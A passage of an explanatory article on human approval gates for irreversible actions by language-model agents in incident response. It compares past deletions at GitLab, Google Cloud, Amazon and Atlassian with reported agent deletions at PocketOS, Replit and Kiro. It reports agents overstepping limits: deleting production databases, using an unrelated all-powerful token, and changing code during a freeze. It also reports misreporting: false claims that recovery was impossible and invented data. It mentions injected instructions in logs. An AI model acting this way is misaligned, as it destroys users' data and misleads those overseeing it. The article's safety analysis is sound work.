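# Human approval for irreversible actions when language models assist incident response

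## Incidents, actions that cannot be undone, and two ways to run the response

Incident response means detecting, diagnosing, limiting and repairing a failure or an attack in a running computer system. Companies with large online services keep engineers on duty for it day and night. They now also use language models for parts of the work. The models can read a system's records, identify a likely cause, and propose a repair or carry one out. Most repairs do little harm if they are wrong, but a few destroy something permanently. The dispute over how far to automate incident response is mostly about whether a person should have to approve those few repairs first, or whether waiting for approval does more harm than it prevents.

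### A slow database at 3 a.m.

In an invented example, an online shop releases a new version of its checkout page at 2:40 in the morning, when few people are buying. By three o'clock, orders that used to take one second take twenty, and some fail. A monitoring program sends an alert, called a page, to the phone of the on-call engineer, who is on duty and responsible for the response. She is asleep. At Google, site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the company's services running, typically have five minutes just to acknowledge a page, according to *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026).

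The shop also runs an agent, a language model with tools that let it run commands as well as write text. One tool searches the logs, the records that programs keep of what they do. Others list recent releases, restart programs and run commands on the database. Before the engineer gets to her laptop, the agent has found that the new checkout page makes the database read through every order the shop has ever taken each time somebody pays. Those searches also write large temporary files, which will fill the disk by about 3:30, and after that the shop can't take orders.

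The shop needs a mitigation, an action that stops the harm whether or not it removes the cause. Rewriting the checkout page can wait. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) lists standard ones: going back to an earlier version, sending traffic to other machines, adding capacity, and blocking whatever triggers the fault. An engineer can use these before she fully understands the failure, but she has to know what kind of failure it is. For example, moving customers off a machine with a bad release helps for only half an hour if the next machine is due to receive the same release by then.

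At 3:04 the agent has four options ready. It could restart the database, which would clear the queue of stuck searches. It could roll back the release. It could free a third of the disk by deleting a table that no program has read for ninety days and whose name ends in "tmp". And it could email the customers whose orders failed.

Each option has a blast radius, meaning how much of the system, and how many of its users, a wrong action could harm. The radius depends on the timing as well as the command. *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's practice by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, gives the example of steering traffic away from a group of servers, which may be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk when the region is at its busiest.

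The agent's speed in this story is realistic. In a promotional example, AWS, Amazon's cloud company, describes its own agent tracing a burst of errors to an overloaded database and a recent code release in four minutes, then suggesting more capacity or a rollback. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a live alarm at the team behind Kiro, an AWS coding tool. The alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and 13 minutes and 35 seconds later the ticket had a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a recommended next step, which left the engineer to read it and decide.

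### Observe, interpret, decide, act

*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk by Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, divides incident response into a loop borrowed from a US Air Force colonel who trained fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act, then look at what has changed and repeat. "Orient" means interpreting the observations. What a company can sensibly hand to a model depends on the step.

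Observing is the easiest task to delegate to an agent, because reading changes nothing. Read-only calls make up 96.9% of the tool calls by the Kiro team's agent. Google runs a read-only system that intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes gathering recent changes and similar past incidents, so the engineer opens a page with that context attached. But Budichenko warned in slides for SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, that an attacker can plant an instruction in text that ends up in the logs, and an agent that reads it may carry it out. The harm depends on what else the agent has permission to do.

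At the interpreting step, the model ranks suspects and writes up the case. Palcuie considers models superhuman at observing but untrustworthy at this step, because they mistake correlation for causation. The study *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* found factual errors in 42% of the incident summaries that a model wrote alone, and important details missing in 35%. Its participants much preferred summaries that a person and a model wrote together. Models have improved since, so the 42% should not be applied to current models, but whoever makes the decision at 3 a.m. still relies on somebody's account of the incident. At the shop, the agent describes the "tmp" table as a leftover, which is a fair inference from the name and the ninety days. The inference is wrong, because the finance department opens the table once a year to prepare the tax return.

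Deciding means choosing the mitigation. A company can let the model suggest one, pick from a fixed list, or choose freely within limits. In the simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, Google's agent chose a restart from a closed set of tools, each labelled with its possible impact, and the engineer typed his consent. The restart failed, though it did no damage and the failure gave the agent a useful clue. The example shows that an engineer can approve an action that looks sensible and safe but turns out to be the wrong remedy.

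Acting means running the command, and a company can build in technical barriers at this stage. A dry run shows what an action would change without changing it. An approval gate blocks an action until an authorised person has agreed to it. The AWS documentation reproduced in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* describes the agent's permissions as the upper limit on what it could do, and separately requires an operator to approve each change at the time it is made. Instructing the model to ask first is a weaker safeguard than permissions or an approval gate, because it works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

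### How far an action can be undone

An action is irreversible if the people responsible for the system cannot restore its earlier state or cannot make good the action's effects. In practice, irreversibility is usually a matter of degree. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The shop's four options meet these conditions to very different extents.

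The restart is close to reversible. It leaves the stored orders unchanged, but customers in the middle of paying lose their connection and a minute or two. The shop can accept that, so the restart is a compensable action, meaning one that nobody can exactly undo but whose remaining effects are limited and acceptable.

A rollback is not always safe. Mace writes that far too many teams think theirs are and learn otherwise during an outage. If the 2:40 release also changed the format of the shop's stored orders, the old version may be unable to read orders placed since. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas add that a generally safe rollback becomes unsafe while the service is receiving new configuration settings. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI speeds up programming. When dozens of changes land in quick succession, rolling back past the faulty one also removes the bug fixes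 and security patches that arrived with it.

Whether deleting the table can be undone depends on preparations that the command does not show. If there is a separate backup that somebody has practised restoring, the shop loses some hours and any changes made since the last copy. Without such a backup, the deletion is permanent. Restoring even a good backup can do harm. In file experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased edits that another person had made later. If the shop restored its whole database to its state at 2:40, it would lose every order taken since.

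An email can't be unread once the recipient has read it, as Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, and no backup reverses a disclosure. Sometimes a second message is good enough. *Task-State Governance (2026)*, a proposal for agents that operate ordinary desktop software, counts a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation can follow it. An email that wrongly apologises for a failed order is therefore a small embarrassment, while one that exposes other customers' addresses can't be repaired, even though the agent would send both with the same tool.

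Computer scientists have therefore moved from asking whether an action is reversible to asking how reversible it is. *POLAR (2026)* traces this shift through earlier work on planning and machine learning. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, and they warn against using such a scale to measure harm. An action that someone can eventually put right may still hurt people badly first.

Vanlightly argues that recovery may need people and mechanisms outside the agent, because the agent may need the same faulty record that caused the loss to reverse it. In Vanlightly's example, a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded, and each move then destroyed a file. When asked to reverse the operation, the agent searched for the files in the folder that had never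 existed.

### Two designs

One way to run the response is to let the model investigate and propose actions, but require human approval for every irreversible one. At the shop, the engineer opens the agent's report at 3:12. She doesn't recognise the "tmp" table, so she refuses the deletion. A dry run of the rollback shows that the old checkout page can read all the new orders, and she approves the rollback at 3:16. The searches stop, disk space frees up, and a colleague corrects the checkout page after breakfast.

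The best argument for this design is that an unnecessary twelve-minute delay loses only twelve minutes of sales, while a mistaken action can lose data permanently. A person may also know something that isn't in any log, or at least recognize that she doesn't know. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It (2026)* tested agents that users falsely accused of a mistake, which often led the agents to damage correct work. A gate that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction by about 72%. But the agent could open the gate with evidence alone, without a person's involvement, and a written rule demanding the same evidence achieved most of the reduction without any gate. The experiment therefore gives some support for pausing to check, but is much weaker evidence about who should do the checking.

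In the other design, self-healing, software detects and repairs a fault without asking anyone, while people set the limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. A self-healing system would have rolled back at 3:04, while the engineer was still asleep. The case for this design predates language models. *Google SRE Book*, a set of reader's notes on Google's manual for running large services, summarizes it as "Humans add latency." Outages and attacks move faster than people do. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, which people who argue for approval tend to overlook. If the database had been slow because an intruder was copying customer records, no later decision could have undone the copying that took place during the twelve-minute wait.

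Advocates of self-healing still propose limits on what the model can do. *POLAR* describes a system called STRATUS that runs repairs in bounded steps. Each step has a saved starting point, and a separate undo agent lists the system's actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. This protects against damage that the measure detects and the saved state can repair. Restoring the saved state can't unsend an email, and the measure wouldn't detect the loss of a table that nobody opens until tax time.

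AWS addresses the same problem with Greenlight, a service released in preview on December 1, 2026. It turns a company's rules for an agent into limits and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent will stay within them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the service responds to a complaint that agents constantly waiting on humans defeat the purpose of automation. The proof doesn't show that the rules themselves are safe. If the shop's rule permits deleting unused temporary tables, an agent can obey it and still delete the tax records.

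Each design also has a weakness on the human side. Approval depends on attention, which declines as requests pile up (approval fatigue). Budichenko writes that keeping a human in the loop "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp what the AI suggests, but in the same slides warns against trusting an agent with high-risk actions without approval. Self-healing deprives engineers of practice. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents, so better automation leaves them less prepared for the failures it can't handle. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reply that trying to preserve manual skills that cannot scale is counterproductive, and that engineers should move on to designing the limits. The worry about lost learning also applies to approval. Palcuie asks what an engineer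 has learned after approving a model's suggestion of a rollback that worked, and admits to having no answer.

Many companies will end up running both designs. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the documentation for its Azure operations agent, describes a Review setting, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves it, and an Autonomous setting, in which the agent acts and then reports. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in live systems. It advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of case they consistently approve. That seems sensible for restarts, which come up often, but a month of good restarts is very little evidence that the agent will handle a once-a-year deletion correctly.

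Opinion is also moving quickly. In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), an episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, Nawaz Dhandala, who runs a monitoring company, was willing to put an AI agent on call but would not have been six months earlier. In Dhandala's setup, a person still reviews the fix before it goes live. The host, Darin Pope, did not expect to be able to give up even that much control.

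Arguments of this sort won't settle which design does better, and real incidents can help only if we ask the same questions about each. Was the action irreversible in the circumstances that night, regardless of the command's name? Who knew that it was? At the shop, the finance department knew, but neither the agent nor the engineer did. Who had a working gate and enough time to stop the action, rather than only a right to complain afterwards? Did stopping or waiting help? Answering that last question requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which somebody has to have measured in a real outage, although we can stipulate it for an invented shop.

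## Three deletions without a language model: GitLab, Google Cloud and Amazon

People and ordinary scripts were deleting live systems long before language models had command-line access. Some of the companies involved published detailed reports, which help to separate the dangers that language models bring from those that already existed. At GitLab, a person typed the command that caused the deletion. At Google Cloud, a timer ran out, and at Amazon, automatic processes interfered with each other.

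### GitLab: the right command on the wrong server

GitLab hosts software projects for programmers. In January 2017 its website ran on one live database server, the primary. A secondary server continuously copied the primary's data, a process called replication, so that it could take over if the primary failed. On the evening of January 31, a surge of load, partly from spam, left the secondary so far behind that replication stopped. The primary had already discarded the records the secondary needed to catch up, so engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy the whole database again.

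The copying program then hung. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that it was silently waiting for the primary to start sending, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer guessed that earlier attempts had left files behind and deleted the directory again, this time on the primary. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained. GitLab's first account (2017), published the day after the deletion, adds that he had meant to sign off earlier because it was getting late, but stayed when replication failed.

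GitLab had several kinds of copy to fall back on, in theory.

| Copy | Its state that night |
|---|---|
| Replication to the secondary | Useless, because engineers had already emptied the secondary |
| Daily export to Amazon's storage service | Missing. The export program was too old for the database and failed on every run, and the mail server rejected the warning emails |
| Disk snapshots at Microsoft's Azure cloud | Never switched on for the database servers, because the company thought its other backups were enough |
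| Automatic daily snapshot for the test system | Working, but almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot for the test system | Working and six hours old. An engineer had happened to make it by hand at 17:20 for an unrelated experiment |

GitLab restored the six-hour-old snapshot. Copying it back took about 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks. GitLab estimates that it permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The programmers' code survived because it was on other servers. No one was responsible for testing the backups, so they had not been tested regularly.

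A colleague asked to approve the command, and shown nothing else, would probably have agreed, because emptying that directory was the correct procedure and someone had already done it once that night. The approver would have needed to see which server the command would run on and how much it would delete. The engineer thought the directory was empty or nearly empty, so a dry run reporting 300 gigabytes would have exposed the mistake even to him, though he was tired and working alone. A careful approver would also have asked about backups, but at 23:30 nobody knew they were broken.

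GitLab chose not to restrict what its engineers could run. It planned clearer labels showing which server they were on, began taking hourly snapshots, and set out to test its restores automatically. It argued that a safer delete command would not prevent disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. That is a good reason to fix backups first, but a weaker reason to leave the command unguarded, since restoring from an hourly snapshot can still lose an hour of other people's work.

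### Google Cloud and UniSuper: a deletion that nobody requested

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, rented a private cloud (a set of virtual machines reserved for one customer) from Google. Google's staff set it up in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the tool then filled in a fixed one-year term, a default nobody knew about at the time. When the term ended, Google's systems deleted the private cloud, and the fund's services went down in May 2024.

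Google normally warns a customer before a deletion, but it sent the warning only when the customer had requested the deletion. UniSuper had made no request, so it received no warning. According to Google Cloud, its operators had followed internal control protocols, and its services have safeguards that include advance notification and "human-in-the-loop, as appropriate". Evidently those safeguards did not cover this route to a deletion, which is why an approval gate has to apply to the deletion itself, whatever triggers it.

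UniSuper had also duplicated its systems in two geographies, but the deletion removed both copies, according to the joint statement it published with Google (UniSuper, 2024). Such duplication protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against the provider deleting the subscription that both copies belong to.

Recovery depended on backups outside the private cloud, but the two accounts differ on where these were. The joint statement credits an additional provider, while Google's later report names its own storage service in the same region and another company's backup software. Engineers from both organisations worked around the clock for several days, and TechSpot reports that UniSuper came back online on May 15.

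Approval in 2023 would have achieved little, because a reviewer would have seen a form with an empty field and objected only if they knew what the blank did. Asking UniSuper to approve the deletion in 2024 would almost certainly have prevented it. UniSuper needed no technical insight to refuse, as long as Google warned UniSuper that it was about to delete a private cloud with live systems on it, and treated no reply as a refusal. Waiting for an answer would only have tied up some of Google's server capacity, so human approval is easier to justify here than in the other two incidents.

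Suspending an account can do similar damage, although it sounds much easier to reverse. On May 19, 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, write that Google gave no warning, and that Railway regained access seven minutes after it filed an urgent ticket. But its disks, machines and network each had to be restored separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours. InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had not publicly explained the suspension. Without an explanation, outsiders can't judge whether waiting for approval would have been harmless, as with UniSuper, or would have let real abuse continue.

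### Amazon: why the repair system could not repair itself

DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so software keeps the directory up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, that software has two parts. A Planner regularly writes a plan listing which machines should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three identical Enactors put the plans into effect, and they run in separate groups of data centres so that the work continues if one fails.

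Before it starts on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. After it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, filled in further detail in a talk of which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, posted an automatic transcript. Only one Enactor at a time can change a given address record, and the others wait and try again. On the night of October 19, 2025, this happened:

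1. One Enactor lost its turn several times in a row. It waited after each attempt, and its plan grew old.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them to every address record and then started its clean-up.
3. The delayed Enactor finally got its turn at DynamoDB's main address record for the region, and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age at the start, and that result was now out of date.
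4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, although that plan was now in force. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time the main record became empty.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in an unlucky order.

The next plan should have refilled the record within a short time, but a feature that engineers had added for safety prevented it. With every update, an Enactor also saves a pointer to the plan most recently in force, so that an operator can return to it. The directory accepts both changes or neither. Since the plan in force no longer existed, the pointer could not be saved, and every update failed. Having three Enactors didn't help, because all three needed the same missing plan. The provision for undoing a change therefore blocked the repair, which is an awkward precedent for designs like STRATUS that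 rely on saved states to make automatic repair safe.

Engineers then had to make the repair themselves, with poor tools. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and took fifteen minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The plans had long random identifiers that tired engineers struggled to tell apart, and many of the repair tools needed a working Enactor. By 12:38 a.m. the engineers had traced the outage to the address record, by 1:15 they had some internal tools running again, and at 2:25 they restored the addresses. Later that morning they finished switching off the address automation in every region, because the same race condition could have happened in any of them.

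Other self-healing systems prolonged the disruption after DynamoDB was back. The service that rents out virtual machines had lost track of many of its physical servers. It tried to re-register them all, but the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no written procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began restricting new work and restarting parts of the system. Automatic health checks then tested new machines before their network connections were ready, and took working capacity out of service as a result. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, which ended the connection errors.

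Having a person approve each clean-up probably would not have helped, and might have made things worse. The approver would have seen a routine request to delete some very old plans, which would have been correct a moment earlier. To catch the error, they would have needed to know which plan was in force at the instant of deletion. The failure came from a gap between a check and the action that relied on it, and waiting for a person to answer would have created another such gap, of at least several seconds. A better safeguard would have been software that repeated the check immediately before deleting and refused to delete the plan in force.

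A review of the original design would not have caught the fault either. When Amazon's engineers later built a mathematical model of the system, they found that the original design was sound and that small changes over the years had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog on how complex systems fail, points out that five separate mechanisms contributed to the failure, all of them meant to improve reliability.

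### Reviewers, backups and what a language model changes

In a fourth incident, reviewers approved a deletion but missed an error in it. In April 2022 the software company Atlassian wanted to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites. The team that requested the removal supplied the ID numbers of whole sites instead of those of the app. Atlassian (2022) reports that colleagues followed the standard review process, checking which function the deletion script called and how, but not what the numbers referred to. The function accepted either kind of number without a warning. A first run on 30 sites had gone well because the numbers for those sites were correct. The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

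This is the best evidence here about human approval, because real reviewers did the review in advance, without the pressure of an outage. They approved a correct command aimed at the wrong things, and a colleague at GitLab might have done the same. To catch the error, they would have needed a list with "entire customer site" written beside each number. An approver can also be right about a procedure and still miss a mistake made while carrying it out. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, in February 2017 an authorised employee following an established procedure mistyped one input and removed far more servers than intended.

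Automation that follows fixed rules makes similar mistakes on a larger scale. The automation chapter of Google's manual for reliability engineers describes a group of machines that deliberately left their first disk unused. A year later, another program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine was empty, and wiped all the group's data. This is the same bad inference as deleting the invented shop's "tmp" table because nobody had read it for ninety days. Perot and Schulman (2018) describe another case, in which a Google engineer tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure, but a faulty query sent every machine in the company's content delivery network.

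Even so, Google defends automatic repair with strong evidence. Moving an advertising database to a standby machine used to take people 30 to 90 minutes, and a program did it in under 30 seconds in 95% of cases. Google's manual says it makes no sense to have a person press a button marked "Allow system to continue to run" for well-defined jobs like this. But that program switched between copies of a database, and a program can be allowed to do that without approval and still need approval to delete a copy.

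Backups affected how much people lost more than who or what deleted the data. Atlassian took up to 14 days to restore service to its customers, but none of them lost more than five minutes of data. Google's wiped machines had live copies elsewhere. GitLab was back within a day but permanently lost six hours of data. A company can recover deleted data if it has a tested backup that the same command can't reach, though 14 days is a long time for customers to be without the software that runs their business.

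None of these failures needed a language model, so accidental deletion by an agent is not new in itself. Agents differ partly because they can combine broad permissions with speed. GitLab's engineer could run any command, but he worked at human speed and recognised his own mistake. Amazon's Enactors were fast but handled only address records. An agent with an engineer's permissions can run the same commands as the engineer at software speed, and such agents have since deleted live systems. Their faults are also harder to repair. Amazon's engineers could freeze a fixed program, model its possible states, find the fault and have a correction running worldwide by October 28. An agent that composes a new command for each incident has no such fixed sequence to correct, so it is more important to limit what any of its commands can destroy.

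## PocketOS, Replit and Kiro: agents that deleted production systems

Coding agents, which write and change software, reportedly deleted parts of live systems in July 2025, December 2025 and April 2026. At PocketOS and, according to press accounts, at Amazon, the agent was working on a fault and chose deletion as the fix. None of the agents was standing in for an on-call engineer, but an agent responding to an outage could make the same choice.

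Denying the agent permission to delete, or requiring a person to approve the action first, could have prevented each deletion. Often the only safeguard was a written request to be careful.

### PocketOS: a repair to the wrong system

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking their vehicles. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, the hosting company whose own account Google Cloud wrongly suspended a month later. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. That fits Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X written the next day, a Saturday. Railway's version comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.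 The two sides agree on most of the sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do that it needed a token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web addresses.
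4. The token happened to give access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send Railway a one-line deletion command.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database, meaning the live one that customers relied on.

The volume had the same name in staging and in production. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He told Aquino that he had watched it happen on his computer, and wondered what was going on when texts arrived about systems going down. So he was present throughout but had no realistic chance to step in.

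Written rules were the first protection to fail. Crane had put safety rules in the project's settings, and Cursor adds its own. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote a long admission quoting a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of source code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover storage at a hosting company. The admission, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusing question and it may not describe what produced the command. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* showed in an experiment that agents often act on false accusations too.

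The second was the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful and that customers had been asking for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some confined to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens led people to the broadest kind. Project tokens limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there. He has a point, because a token for managing the live service's web addresses has to work in the live environment, so confining it to that environment might not have prevented the volume's deletion.

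The last protection was Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion, but it applied only to volumes deleted through the company's website. When a program sent the same request through the API, the software interface that agents tend to use, Railway deleted the volume immediately. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about another customer's volume, deleted on April 13, and added that the API documentation warned of permanent deletion.

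PocketOS couldn't restore its data from its own backups because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. The newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Crane's post instead says that after more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps. Computing reports that the recovery took two days, and according to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all its data back. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, but Railway keeps separate copies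 at another site in case of disaster.

PocketOS therefore could not reverse the loss, but Railway could. Nobody at PocketOS could know this for two days, and the Saturday was lost whether or not the data could be recovered.

Waiting for approval would have caused almost no harm, since work on a test environment can wait. Whether approval would have prevented the deletion depends on what the request showed Crane. A request to delete a volume whose name staging and production shared might well have looked harmless. He would surely have refused if the request had shown that the live service was using the volume. Crane now wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests requiring someone to type the volume's name, but an agent could do that too. He also suggests a text message to a person's phone, which would meet his requirement as long as the agent can't read the message.

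Railway chose instead to delay every volume deletion by 48 hours, whichever route the request takes. Nobody has to approve the deletion, but people have time to notice a mistake. The delay is long enough for a deletion like this one, which customers reported within minutes, but it would be far too short for the invented shop's "tmp" table.

Computing reports that many people on X blamed PocketOS. They had some reason to, because the company had left a powerful token in a file its agent could read, and its only independent backup was three months old. But Crane didn't know what the token could do, and he was using a leading model with safety rules in place, much as the vendors recommend.

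### Replit: a recovery that the agent called impossible

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. He had declared a freeze, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On the ninth day of the project, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

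SaaStr later said that the agent ran destructive commands after some database searches came back empty. The commands affected real records because the app used one database for both testing and live data, though SaaStr had assumed there were two.

SaaStr also says the agent kept changing code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin mentioned the eleven warnings in a video where he described other errors, including a database of 4,000 invented people. The warnings may not all have concerned the freeze or the deletion. The freeze is better documented. It existed only as text in a conversation, whereas an ordinary software company can enforce a freeze by locking its release system. Lemkin found no way to enforce one on Replit. When he tried again on July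 20, the agent changed code within seconds.

The agent's false claims about recovery matter as much for incident response as the deletion itself. When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent said it had destroyed every version and that a rollback couldn't restore a database. Lemkin posted on July 19 that "the rollback did work", and Fortune reports that he recovered the data himself. A user who trusted the agent might have given up on records that were still there.

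Lemkin and much of the press called this lying, but the agent may have just produced a confident wrong answer, because according to SaaStr it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The effect is much the same for whoever is responsible for the system. An agent's judgment about whether something can be undone needs checking, and it can be wrong in either direction. The PocketOS agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system.

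Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate databases for testing and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted they would enforce a freeze.

Replit's documentation in December 2026 describes much stricter controls. The agent can't modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags any database change that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy of the live system, and waits for the user's approval before applying anything. Replit can restore a deleted production database within seven days of its deletion.

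Those protections would very probably have prevented the 2025 deletion, because they don't depend on the agent following instructions. They still depend partly on the person approving changes. If a user renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when prompted, the data in it is lost. The documentation also mentions apps that connect to another database with a password the owner has stored in the workspace. The ban on changes covers Replit's own production database, so an owner who stores such a password may recreate PocketOS's problem.

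### Kiro: a disputed outage at Amazon

Kiro is an AWS coding tool, and the team behind it lets an agent diagnose its alarms. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage in December 2025, which Amazon strongly disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives both accounts.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a system that customers use for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would have. Several employees also described another outage, which involved Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said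 that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon attributes the December interruption to user error. It says a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) gave the engineer more access than expected, which could happen with any developer tool or without one. It calls the event brief and extremely limited. Only Cost Explorer, the tool customers use to track their AWS spending, went down, in one of 39 regions (one of the two in mainland China), and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

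Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as an event affecting AWS.

Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts of the December outage are closer than the headlines suggest. Amazon's published reply doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment or give a different figure for the duration, and the Financial Times also reported the broad permissions. They disagree over whether to call the deletion or the permissions the cause, but anyone designing an approval gate has to deal with both. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, as GitLab's engineer did with his. But neither account gives evidence on whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete and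 rebuild a live environment.

It is also unclear from the accounts what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. The engineer may have seen and approved it, in which case the gate worked and the reviewer made a mistake. Or somebody may have switched the requests off earlier, leaving no gate. Neither side reports any lost data, so the deletion looks compensable, since AWS could rebuild the environment after some hours without the service.

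Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that user error alone was to blame. Amazon answers that it learns from every incident, however small. Peer review is a reasonable response on either view, since it involves someone other than the engineer who started the job. But peer review for "production access" could mean reviewing each change, or only the grant of permission, after which an agent might run any number of commands. Reviewers can also miss mistakes, as Atlassian's did when they approved the deletion of 883 customer sites.

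After outages left customers of Amazon's online shop unable to check out or see prices, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote to staff in March 2026. He said the weekly operations meeting would partly cover new guardrails on engineers' use of AI, Fortune (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, adds that a briefing note linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes. According to a Fortune (2026) follow-up, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

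Amazon describes the meeting as routine and denies the reported sign-off rule. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

In the incident that Amazon does acknowledge, an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have rejected the advice but carried it out personally. Amazon adds that its systems let the error spread further than it should have. An approver who reads only the agent's summary could make the same mistake, so the approver also needs to see something the agent didn't write, such as the current state of the system.

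### Why an instruction to ask first is not an approval gate

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent the kind of rule that is supposed to prevent these accidents. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account on February 23, 2026, and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

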